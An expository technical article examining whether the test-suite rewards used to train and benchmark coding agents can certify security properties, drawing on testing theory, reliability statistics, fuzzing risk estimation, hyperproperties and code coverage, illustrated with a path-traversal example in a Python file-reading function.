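# Can test-suite rewards certify safety properties of agent-written code?

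## What does a test-suite reward check, and what would a certificate need?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project with little or no human help. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and submits the changed program. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests on the agent's code. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise as the standard recipe for training software engineering agents. Public benchmarks rank trained agents in much the same way.

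A passed test is evidence that a program does what its users want in the case tried. Users also want a program never to do certain things, such as show one customer another customer's files or run a stranger's text as a command. Such requirements make up much of software security. How much a passed test suite shows about them depends on how the tests work and on exactly what each requirement means.

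### Tests, suites and oracles

A test runs a program on an input and judges the outcome. The test oracle is whatever does the judging. In an example-based test, a programmer chooses an input and writes down the expected outcome in advance, so the oracle is a simple comparison. A crash detector or a human reader can also serve as the oracle. Judging the outcome is often harder than running the program. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". A test suite is a finite set of tests. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a reference guide for software engineers, defines testing as checking for expected behaviour on finitely many cases, chosen from a usually infinite domain of possible runs.

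Suppose a web service keeps each user's files in a separate folder and needs a function that returns a file by name. An agent hands in this Python code:

```python
import os

def read_user_file(folder, name):
    if name == "":
        raise ValueError("empty name")
    path = os.path.join(folder, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function rejects an empty name, joins the folder and the name into one path, and returns the contents of the file at that path. Alice's folder is `/data/alice`, and the suite has four example-based tests:

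```python
def test_existing_file():
    assert read_user_file("/data/alice", "notes.txt") == "hello"

def test_nested_file():
    assert read_user_file("/data/alice", "work/plan.txt") == "draft"

def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_user_file("/data/alice", "absent.txt")

def test_empty_name():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_user_file("/data/alice", "")
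```

All four tests pass. The first two compare the returned text with the expected text, and the last two check that the function stops with the right kind of error.

Now someone requests the name `../other/key`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the operating system treats `/data/alice/../other/key` as `/data/other/key`, and the function returns a file that lies outside Alice's folder. The flaw is a well-known one. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, lists it as CWE-22, path traversal. One containment check repairs it:

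```python
def read_user_file(folder, name):
    if name == "":
        raise ValueError("empty name")
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:   # containment check
        raise PermissionError("outside the user's folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

`realpath` resolves any double dots and links in a path, and the check then refuses any path outside the user's folder. The repaired function also passes all four tests, so the suite gives the same result for the secure and insecure versions.

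### From test results to a reward

The usual way of grading an agent's work on a real project comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the change that human developers accepted to resolve it. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, and produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the problem's tests. The problem counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes.

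Those tests come from the projects themselves. Jimenez and colleagues ran each project's tests before and after the human change, and kept a problem only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour. The remaining tests, now called pass-to-pass tests, pass both before and after the change and check existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 additional tests of existing behaviour per problem, but only 40% of the problems had two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, only one test checked everything that was requested. This selection favours tests that distinguish the old code from the human fix. A test for forbidden behaviour is included only if the fix concerned that behaviour or the project's developers had already written one.

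Training reuses this procedure. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a training recipe for an open language model in which the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When the agent finishes, the training software uploads the tests into the sandbox, runs them on the state the agent left, and returns a reward of 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. Intermediate steps receive no reward, and no second model is used to grade the work. A test-suite reward is any training reward that software computes from whether, or to what extent, an agent's code passes a test suite.

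"How far" needs a formula. Write *o*₁, …, *o*ₘ for the outcomes of the *m* tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The all-or-nothing reward is the product of the outcomes, which is 1 only if every factor is 1. The pass-rate reward is their average:

R(all-or-nothing) = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ

R(pass rate) = (*o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₘ) / *m*

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, combined the two. Their reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the patch satisfies, but it drops to zero if even one pass-to-pass test fails. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests, so it cannot write code to fit them line by line. For a task with 12 fail-to-pass and 100 pass-to-pass tests, the three formulas give quite different numbers:

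| Patch | All-or-nothing | Pass rate | Gated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Satisfies 3 of 12 new tests, breaks nothing | 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Satisfies all 12 new tests, breaks 1 old one | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Passes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent rewarded by the plain pass rate earns 0.89 for leaving the program unchanged. This example is close to real conditions. Xu and colleagues found that most issues in their training set had far more pass-to-pass than fail-to-pass tests, and performance soon collapsed when they trained on the raw pass rate. The harm was milder on shorter code-generation problems, where *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that the pass rate sped up early learning but did not raise final performance.

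The choice of formula matters a good deal for training, but for security all three have the same limitation. Each depends only on the test outcomes, so two programs with the same outcomes get the same reward, whatever they do on other inputs. Both versions of `read_user_file` get a reward of 1 in every column.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, is a widely used method for updating a model based on rewards. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The training software takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is called the advantage. Attempts that score above the group's average have a positive advantage, and the update makes their text more likely. Attempts that score below it have a negative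 advantage, and their text becomes less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only an attempt's standing relative to others on the same prompt counts. Mehta and colleagues drew eight attempts per task and used a close relative of GRPO, while *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a version that compares each attempt with the average of the others. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

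### Safety properties

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides correctness claims into two kinds. A safety property "states that something will not happen", while a liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually finishes. Lamport studied programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all, so he wanted proofs instead. In his opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer.

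Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, stated the idea formally. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of program states; a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property *P* is a set of executions, the acceptable ones, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. Let σᵢ stand for the first *i* states of σ. Then *P* is a safety property if the following holds:

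For every execution σ outside *P* there is some *i* such that, for every continuation β, the execution σᵢβ is also outside *P*.

When an execution violates a safety property, it goes wrong at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. For `read_user_file`, the bad event is opening a file outside the user's folder. Once the function has opened `/data/other/key`, the run violates the property, even if the program closes the file a moment later. Any violation therefore shows up in a finite run, so a test can in principle catch it, provided that someone supplies an input that triggers the event and an oracle that recognises it. A finite run can't show that a liveness property has been violated, because the awaited event may still happen later.

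Under this definition, a safety property covers every execution of the program, and therefore every name that anyone might request, but a test exercises only one execution.

Not every security requirement is a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that access control is one, because each forbidden run contains a recognisable forbidden operation. Restrictions on information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about secret data, are not. For example, a login page might answer slightly faster when a user name does not exist. Each answer is unobjectionable on its own, and the leak appears only when someone compares several runs. Some availability requirements are safety properties and others are not. "Nobody waits longer than thirty seconds" is one, but "nobody waits for ever" is not, because a finite wait never refutes it. Preventing path traversal is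 an access control requirement, so `read_user_file` is a favourable case for testing.

In ordinary speech, "safe" means roughly that a thing will do no harm, but a formal safety property concerns only the bad event it names. The repaired `read_user_file` could delete Alice's notes after returning them and still satisfy containment. A safety property also does not require a program to be useful. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A version of `read_user_file` that refused every request would stay within the folder but fail the tests for existing and nested files. Those two tests rule out this trivial way of being safe, but they do not rule out the traversal.

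### What a certificate adds

A certificate here is evidence that justifies a stated bound on how often a program can violate a property. The bound can be zero, as in "for any name, this version of `read_user_file` never opens a file outside the folder", or a frequency, as in "among requests like last month's, at most one in ten thousand opens such a file". A claim of zero over all names requires a proof or something equally exhaustive. A claim about frequency can rest on statistical sampling if the sample is drawn from the requests the claim covers.

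Either way, someone has to state the property, the range of runs and the assumptions. The repaired function shows why the assumptions matter. It first works out where a path leads and then opens the file. An attacker who can create links inside the folder might swap one in after the check, redirecting the path before the function opens the file. The claim of zero therefore holds only if nobody changes the folder's links between the two steps. A certificate that left out this condition would be false for some real systems.

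The evidence must also persuade people who have no reason to trust whoever wrote the code. Lamport described a formal proof as one with enough detail, in a precise enough system, for a computer to check it. This is valuable when the author is a coding agent, because people can then rely on a small, well-understood checking program instead of the agent's word.

By comparison, a reward of 1 for `read_user_file` shows only that the function gave the expected outcomes for four particular names. It provides no bound. A programmer picked the names by hand, so they are not a random sample from which to estimate a failure rate, and no argument extends the result to other names. Adding a traversal test would improve the suite, but the reward would still not show how the function handles untested names.

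### What fraction of failures do tests detect?

Tests certify nothing, but they might still detect most security failures. The share a suite detects, called the detection fraction, depends heavily on what one counts, usually possible inputs, seeded faults (errors that researchers plant on purpose) or real insecure patches. Suppose the suite for `read_user_file` gains a fifth test, which passes only if the function refuses a request for `../other/key`.

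The improved suite still tries only one of a practically unlimited number of names that lead to the same file. Examples include `../other/key`, `./../other/key` and `work/../../other/key`. The name `/data/other/key` also leads there, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the name begins with a slash.

For a count by seeded faults, suppose we plant four errors in the repaired function, one at a time: deleting the empty-name check, returning an empty text instead of the file's contents, joining the folder and the name in the wrong order, and deleting the containment check. The five tests detect all four errors, a score of 100%. The original four tests detected three, or 75%, but missed the deleted containment check, the only error that let a user read outside the folder.

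The detection fraction is different again for patches that agents really submit. Suppose agents submitted ten insecure versions. Six have no check, and the other four refuse any name that contains two dots, which blocks `../other/key` but lets `/data/other/key` through. The five tests reject the first six and accept the other four, so the detection fraction is 60%.

The same suite therefore scores close to zero, 100% or 60%, depending on whether we count inputs, seeded errors or real patches. Counting inputs understates the suite, because one well-chosen name can expose a flaw that countless names would trigger. The seeded score depends on which errors someone thought to plant, and in this case nobody thought of the half-right check. Real patches come closest to what a user of agent-written code wants to know, but the score changes with the agent, and someone must first find the insecure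 patches without relying on the suite. Comparing such numbers is an old problem in the field. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl complained in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that empirical research on testing had never widely adopted a common, rigorous foundation, which made its results hard to generalise and compare. A statement that "the tests catch 90% of vulnerabilities" has no definite meaning unless its author specifies what was counted.

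## What can a finite set of passing tests prove?

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". The insecure `read_user_file`, which passes all four of its tests, is an example. But the remark is too strong if taken literally, and Dijkstra allowed for exceptions in the same essay, as the newsletter issue *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Passing tests prove a program correct under some conditions, and under others they support an upper limit on how often it fails.

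### When passing tests amount to a proof

The simplest exception is exhaustive testing. If a function accepts finitely many inputs and always treats the same input the same way, an acceptable outcome on every input proves it correct. This is practical for small domains. A function of one 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. Böhme (2023), a researcher on automated testing, said in a talk that his machine generates 4 billion random inputs in about 6.3 seconds, although running and judging them takes longer. At that speed, generating every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 900 years. There are about 10³⁶ possible file names of exactly 20 characters from a 64-character alphabet alone, and the outcome of `read_user_file` also depends on which files and links the disk holds.

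A proof from a smaller suite needs an argument that the chosen inputs can stand for the rest. Goodenough and Gerhart set out what that argument must establish in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). A test criterion is a rule for deciding which suites are thorough enough. It is reliable if the suites that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one suite that meets the criterion fails. Their theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, and one suite that meets it passes, the program is correct on every input. If the program were wrong on some input, at least one suite that meets the criterion would fail because the criterion is valid. Every such suite would then fail because the criterion is reliable, which contradicts the fact that one passed.

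The insecure version of `read_user_file` violates the requirement that it never open a file outside the folder. The criterion "test any one name" is valid, because a suite that meets it might contain `../other/key` and expose the flaw, but it is unreliable, because a suite containing only `notes.txt` passes. If the folder contains no links, every suite that meets the criterion "test only names without slashes or double dots" passes, so that criterion is reliable but invalid. Testing all names would be both reliable and valid, but it is impossible. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a test is reliable. Reliability depends on which errors the program contains, and the tester doesn't know them.

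Howden proved in 1976 that no general procedure can find a conclusive test suite for every program, meaning a finite suite that the program passes only if it is correct on every input. Such a suite always exists, since any suite with a failing input is conclusive for a wrong program, and any suite at all is conclusive for a correct one. To prove that no procedure can always find one, take any program *Q* and build a second program that accepts a whole number *n*, runs *Q* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *Q* has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second program is required to return 0 on every input. It is then correct exactly when *Q* never finishes, so running a conclusive suite on it would settle whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can settle that question for every program, so no procedure can always find a conclusive suite.

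Later theorists looked for weaker conditions that a tester might be able to meet. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the inputs into "revealing subdomains". In the simplest case, a subdomain is revealing if the program is either right on all of its inputs or wrong on all of them, so one test shows which. Names that begin with a slash and lead outside the folder look like such a subdomain. But if an agent's code refuses `/data/other/key` and accepts `/data/other/diary`, the subdomain is not revealing, and a tester would have to read the code to learn that.

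Budd and Angluin (1982) examined two senses in which test data might demonstrate correctness. In the first, as Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe it, the specification is itself an executable program, and examples of inputs and outputs must show that it is equivalent to the program under test. The second is relative to a stated set of alternative programs, and the suite must distinguish the program under test from every alternative that behaves differently. If the set contains a correct program and the program under test gives the correct outcome on every test, the two must be equivalent, because otherwise some test would have distinguished them.

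This second kind of proof is possible, but it assumes that the set of alternatives is complete. The five tests for `read_user_file` distinguish the repaired version from the four versions with planted errors. If an agent's function is known to be one of those five programs, passing proves that it is the repaired one. The half-right check, which rejects double dots but accepts a leading slash, is not in any of those programs, and a function that uses it also passes all five tests.

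### A failure rate from tests that all pass

A weaker, statistical conclusion requires no knowledge of the code. Suppose each test input is drawn independently at random from the distribution of real users' requests, which engineers call the operational profile. Let *p* be the failure rate, the probability that the program fails on one such input. A single test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

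Now choose a small number δ, such as 0.05, and suppose that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ δ.

A program with a failure rate of *p* or more would then pass all *n* tests with probability at most δ. When all the tests do pass, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below *p*. Solving for the number of tests gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% confidence, ln 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so the required number of tests is about 3/*p*.

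| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% or more |
| 67 | 4.4% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more |
| 13 billion | 1 in 2³² or more |

Four passing tests, the number in the original suite for `read_user_file`, would not rule out a program that fails on half of all requests. Sixty-seven still allow about one failure in 23 requests, and that is somewhat more than the median of 51 tests of existing behaviour that Jimenez and colleagues counted per SWE-bench problem. The last row is for a function that misbehaves on just one value of a 32-bit input. Ruling out such a trigger with 95% confidence takes about 13 billion random tests, whereas trying each of the 4.3 billion values once would rule it out completely.

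The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would pass a program at or above the stated failure rate at most one time in twenty. This holds for a single program, fixed before anyone draws the tests. Suppose an agent writes 20 different versions, each with a 4.4% failure rate, and submits the first that passes 67 fresh random tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the original guarantee, someone has to test the chosen version again on newly drawn tests.

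When a failure can kill, the number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would expect to wait 114 years. The calculation assumes a constant failure probability per input, and Butler and Finelli noted that a varying one would require even more testing.

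Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from a program's debugging history. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. In a favourable case they identified, a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, so testing would take only 16 days. It would take far longer for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

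Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

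*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%, and reaching the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation. An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief. In one example, an observer who tests for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

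A developer's good record can contribute to such belief, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we treat a coding agent as the method, then after 98 secure programs in a row, the expected probability that the next one is secure is 99%, provided that the new task resembles the old ones.

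Tests can still produce useful figures for less demanding goals. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. A bound of one failure in 10,000 ordinary requests takes about 30,000 tests, which is practical for a function as quick as `read_user_file`. For security, this bound is not enough because it doesn't cover the unusual requests an attacker might send.

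### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The bound requires randomly drawn tests, but programmers pick example-based tests by hand, so putting *n* = 67 into the formula for a hand-written suite gives a meaningless number. Testers also can't assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who compared software with a bridge. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict the rest because it responds continuously to load. Software responds in jumps, so one extra character in a file name can completely change how a program behaves.

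Suppose the testers replay 30,000 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic. Nearly all users open their own files by clicking on them, so probably no file name in the sample leads outside the user's folder. The insecure `read_user_file` then passes every test. The testers conclude that fewer than one in 10,000 requests like last month's opens a forbidden file. They may well be right, but an attacker who types `../other/key` still gets the file on the first attempt.

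The reason is that a failure rate belongs to a program together with a distribution of inputs. Write *Q*(*x*) for the probability that a user sends input *x*. The failure rate is then

*p*(*Q*) = the sum of *Q*(*x*) over all inputs *x* on which the program fails.

If users start sending inputs with different probabilities *Q*′(*x*), the old bound can still be useful if the change is limited. When no input becomes more than *c* times as likely as before, *p*(*Q*′) is at most *c* × *p*(*Q*). For example, doubling the frequency of some requests at most doubles the failure rate. But an attacker can send a failing input every time. If that input had a probability of one in 2³² under ordinary use, then *c* is 2³², and the bound from 30,000 tests becomes far greater than 1, so it doesn't rule out any failure rate.

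Littlewood and Strigini had warned about a milder form of the problem. They wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one. An attacker changes the environment in a particularly bad way, by choosing inputs that make the program fail.

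### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

A tester can respond by imitating the attacker. A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, and runs the program on each one. Another program checks for signs of trouble, such as a crash or an access to memory outside the permitted range. Attackers use fuzzers too, so a long search that finds nothing seems to be some evidence that the program is secure. Böhme became interested in how much evidence it provides when he met a company whose fuzzer was part of the process for certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how long to run the fuzzer or how much risk was allowable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

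Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed an answer from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest sees some species many times and others only once, and wants to know how many remain unseen. Böhme treats each test input as a captured insect and each kind of program behaviour, such as executing a particular branch of the code, as a species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input shows a behaviour that no earlier input has shown. The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts it at

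*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. To see why, suppose each input shows one behaviour, and remove one input at random from the sample. The removed input would have been a discovery relative to the others only if its behaviour occurred once, and the chance of that is *f*₁/*n*. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 20 in a million.

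If a search has found no errors, an input that exposed one would show a new behaviour. The discovery probability is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes an error. If the inputs are independent draws, the earlier formula also limits this risk, to about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The ecological approach also estimates how much of the program's behaviour is unexplored and forecasts how far the risk would fall if the fuzzer ran longer.

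Real inputs execute many branches at once, which distorts the Good–Turing estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the first input executes 23 branches, all seen once, so *f*₁/*n* is 23, which cannot be a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that contain at least one behaviour seen only once. On eight real programs, its median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. Both methods still greatly overstated the chance of finding an actual bug, which wastes testing time but does not create false confidence. For the Assimp library, where the true risk at the start was about 4 in 100,000, the average relative error was about 1,090 for Good–Turing and 53 for the new method.

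A fuzzer's search method can create false confidence. A blackbox fuzzer doesn't observe the program's internals, so its inputs can be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Most popular fuzzers are greybox: they record which code each input executes, keep the inputs that reach new code, and build later inputs from them. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the search. Böhme's experiments for *STADS*, which totaled 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, suggested that the estimates were reasonably accurate even for a greybox fuzzer. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understated the risk. An engineer who relied on them might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the level they reported. The paper proposed new estimators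 to correct this, but the correction is hard to get right. When Lee and Böhme tested one existing greybox estimator, its estimates of the discovery probability were at least a hundred times too low on all eight programs.

Böhme acknowledges that even an accurate estimate is limited in scope. It gives the chance that an attacker finds an error with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the tester had. It does not account for an attacker who reads the source code and works out the right input. It also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery runs low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate battery levels will never trigger that flaw.

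The estimate also depends on an oracle that detects the failure. Memory errors are relatively easy to detect automatically, but `read_user_file` does not crash or corrupt memory when it opens the wrong file. It returns text, just as it does for a legitimate request. A fuzzer whose only oracle is a crash detector could send `../other/key` a thousand times without reporting a failure.

### Properties that no single run can violate

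Opening a forbidden file is at least an event that a suitable oracle could spot within one run. Leaks of secret information can be harder to pin down. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, which, as *Bridging the Gap* (2024) explains, requires that sensitive information never flow to users with low privileges. For a deterministic program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a secret *s* and produces a public output, the requirement is:

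For every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′, *f*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*, *s*′).

The following function violates it:

```python
def reply(public, secret):
    if secret > 4:
        return public + 1
    return public
```

An observer who sends 3 to `reply` and receives 4 learns that the secret is greater than 4. Yet no single run of `reply` is evidence of a leak, because every run could also have come from one of two harmless functions. One always returns `public + 1`, so like `reply` it returns 4 when the public input is 3 and the secret is 5. The other always returns `public`, so like `reply` it returns 3 when the public input is 3 and the secret is 2. Any list of forbidden runs that rules out `reply` would therefore also rule out a function that leaks nothing.

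Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property, a set of acceptable executions, is thus too narrow for noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced a broader one in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, and a program satisfies it if the complete set of the program's possible executions is one of the permitted sets. Hyperproperties can therefore express requirements about how runs relate to one another, such as secure information flow and service level agreements. For example, a promise that the average response time over all runs will stay below one second applies to the whole set, so a few slow runs cannot refute it if the others are fast enough.

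Noninterference is easier to refute than an average because two runs suffice. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) uses the term "hypertest" for a test made of a pair of inputs. One of its examples keeps the public input at 3 and changes the secret from 5 to 2. On `reply`, those two runs return 4 and 3, and the difference proves a leak. The oracle only compares the two outputs, so it needs no list of correct answers. This approach is related to metamorphic testing. *HyperGI* (2021) uses the same comparison to locate and then repair leaks in a program.

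Tests of this kind can also find leaks outside the program's ordinary output. *ct-fuzz* (He, Emmi and Ciocarlie, 2019) extends greybox fuzzers to compare two executions and look for differences. The tool quickly found timing leaks in popular cryptographic software, meaning that the time a calculation took depended on a secret key. A conventional fuzzer would miss such a leak, because both executions finish normally.

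Passing hypertests have the same limits as other passing tests. Secrets of 5 and 6 both make `reply` return 4, so a suite with only that pair passes. Testers can draw pairs at random and apply the zero-failure bound, counting any difference between the two outputs as a failure. If a function changes its output for only one 32-bit secret, a random pair of different secrets includes that value with probability 2 in 2³². Ruling out such a leak with 95% confidence would take about 6.4 billion pairs. For leaks that vary in size, *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates the probability that a longer search would find a larger difference than any seen so far. It uses the statistics of rare extremes because the search alone doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

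Random pairs are still very good at exposing flawed designs. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes random tests on a simple machine that was meant to keep secret data from influencing public data. For the bugs that were hardest to find, the shortest programs that revealed a leak were 10 to 15 instructions long, far too long for naive exhaustive testing. The paper presents such tests mainly as a way to remove errors early, so that effort on proofs goes to designs that are correct or nearly so.

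## Does high code coverage mean security faults would be caught?

Testers cannot try every input or predict what an attacker will send, so they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or other parts that their tests run. Coverage is easy to compute and gives a figure even when every test passes, which is when testers most need some way to judge the test suite. Many companies require a minimum level of coverage.

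### What the coverage criteria count

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the test suite runs. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of outcomes that the suite produces at points where execution can take different paths, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. A suite is "adequate" for a criterion when it reaches 100%. One test can run every statement of an `if` without an `else` by making the condition true, but branch adequacy requires another test that makes it false.

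Stricter criteria examine the conditions inside a decision. This check, for example, has two:

```python
if ".." in name or name.startswith("/"):
    raise PermissionError("outside the user's folder")
```

Branch adequacy takes only two tests, one name that the check refuses and one that it accepts, so the suite may never try a name with a leading slash. Multiple condition coverage requires every combination of true and false, which is 2ⁿ tests for *n* conditions, or four here. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires each condition and decision to be both true and false across the tests, and each condition to change the decision's outcome on its own. The names `notes.txt`, `../other/key` and `/data/other/key` meet this requirement. The check accepts the first, and each of the others makes one condition true, which causes the check to refuse the name. MC/DC takes at least *n*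 + 1 tests, so a decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 instead of 1,024. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

The insecure `read_user_file` contains one decision with one condition, `name == ""`. The test with an empty name makes it true, and the test for an existing file makes it false and runs all the remaining statements. The four original tests therefore achieve full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, yet they miss the path traversal. Coverage doesn't reveal this fault because it is a missing check, which has no line or branch to cover.

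The same four tests score worse on the repaired function, because none of them asks for a file outside the folder:

| Version of `read_user_file` | Statements run | Branches taken |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Repaired | 7 of 8 (88%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Deleting the containment check thus raises the suite's coverage. A coverage report on the repaired version shows that the line that refuses a request is untested, which prompts the developer to test it. The insecure version has no such line, so its report doesn't prompt the developer to write that test, even though the test matters more there.

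*Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that tests could run all the code around Heartbleed, one of the best-known security flaws, any number of times without exposing it. The flaw was in the encryption library OpenSSL, in code that lets one computer send another a short message along with a number that gives the message's length. The receiver copies that many bytes into its reply, but the faulty code didn't check the number against the message's actual length. An attacker who sent a short message and claimed a long one got back whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the server's private keys. A message with the correct length runs the same copying instruction without causing this leak, so a test can cover the instruction and still miss the fault.

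### From executing a fault to detecting it

A test can execute faulty code without detecting the fault. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, introduced a technique for estimating three probabilities for a section of a program: that a run executes it (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation). Later researchers added a fourth step, because a wrong output goes undetected if no oracle checks it. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) traces this history to the current model, called RIPR for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. In this model, a test must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's state incorrect, the incorrect state must propagate to something observable, and the oracle must detect it.

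The chance that a test detects a fault is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(detect) = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(reveal | propagate)

Each factor after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Coverage concerns only the first factor.

**Illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose a tester runs the insecure `read_user_file` on random non-empty names.

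| Step | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The run passes the point where the check is missing | 1 |
| Infect | The path leads outside the user's folder | 0.001 |
| Propagate | The file exists and the function returns its text | 0.5 |
| Reveal | The oracle recognises the text as forbidden | 0.2 |

The product is 0.0001, so one test in 10,000 detects the flaw even though every test reaches it. A suite of 67 such tests has a 0.7% chance of finding it. If a crash detector were the only oracle, the last factor would be zero.

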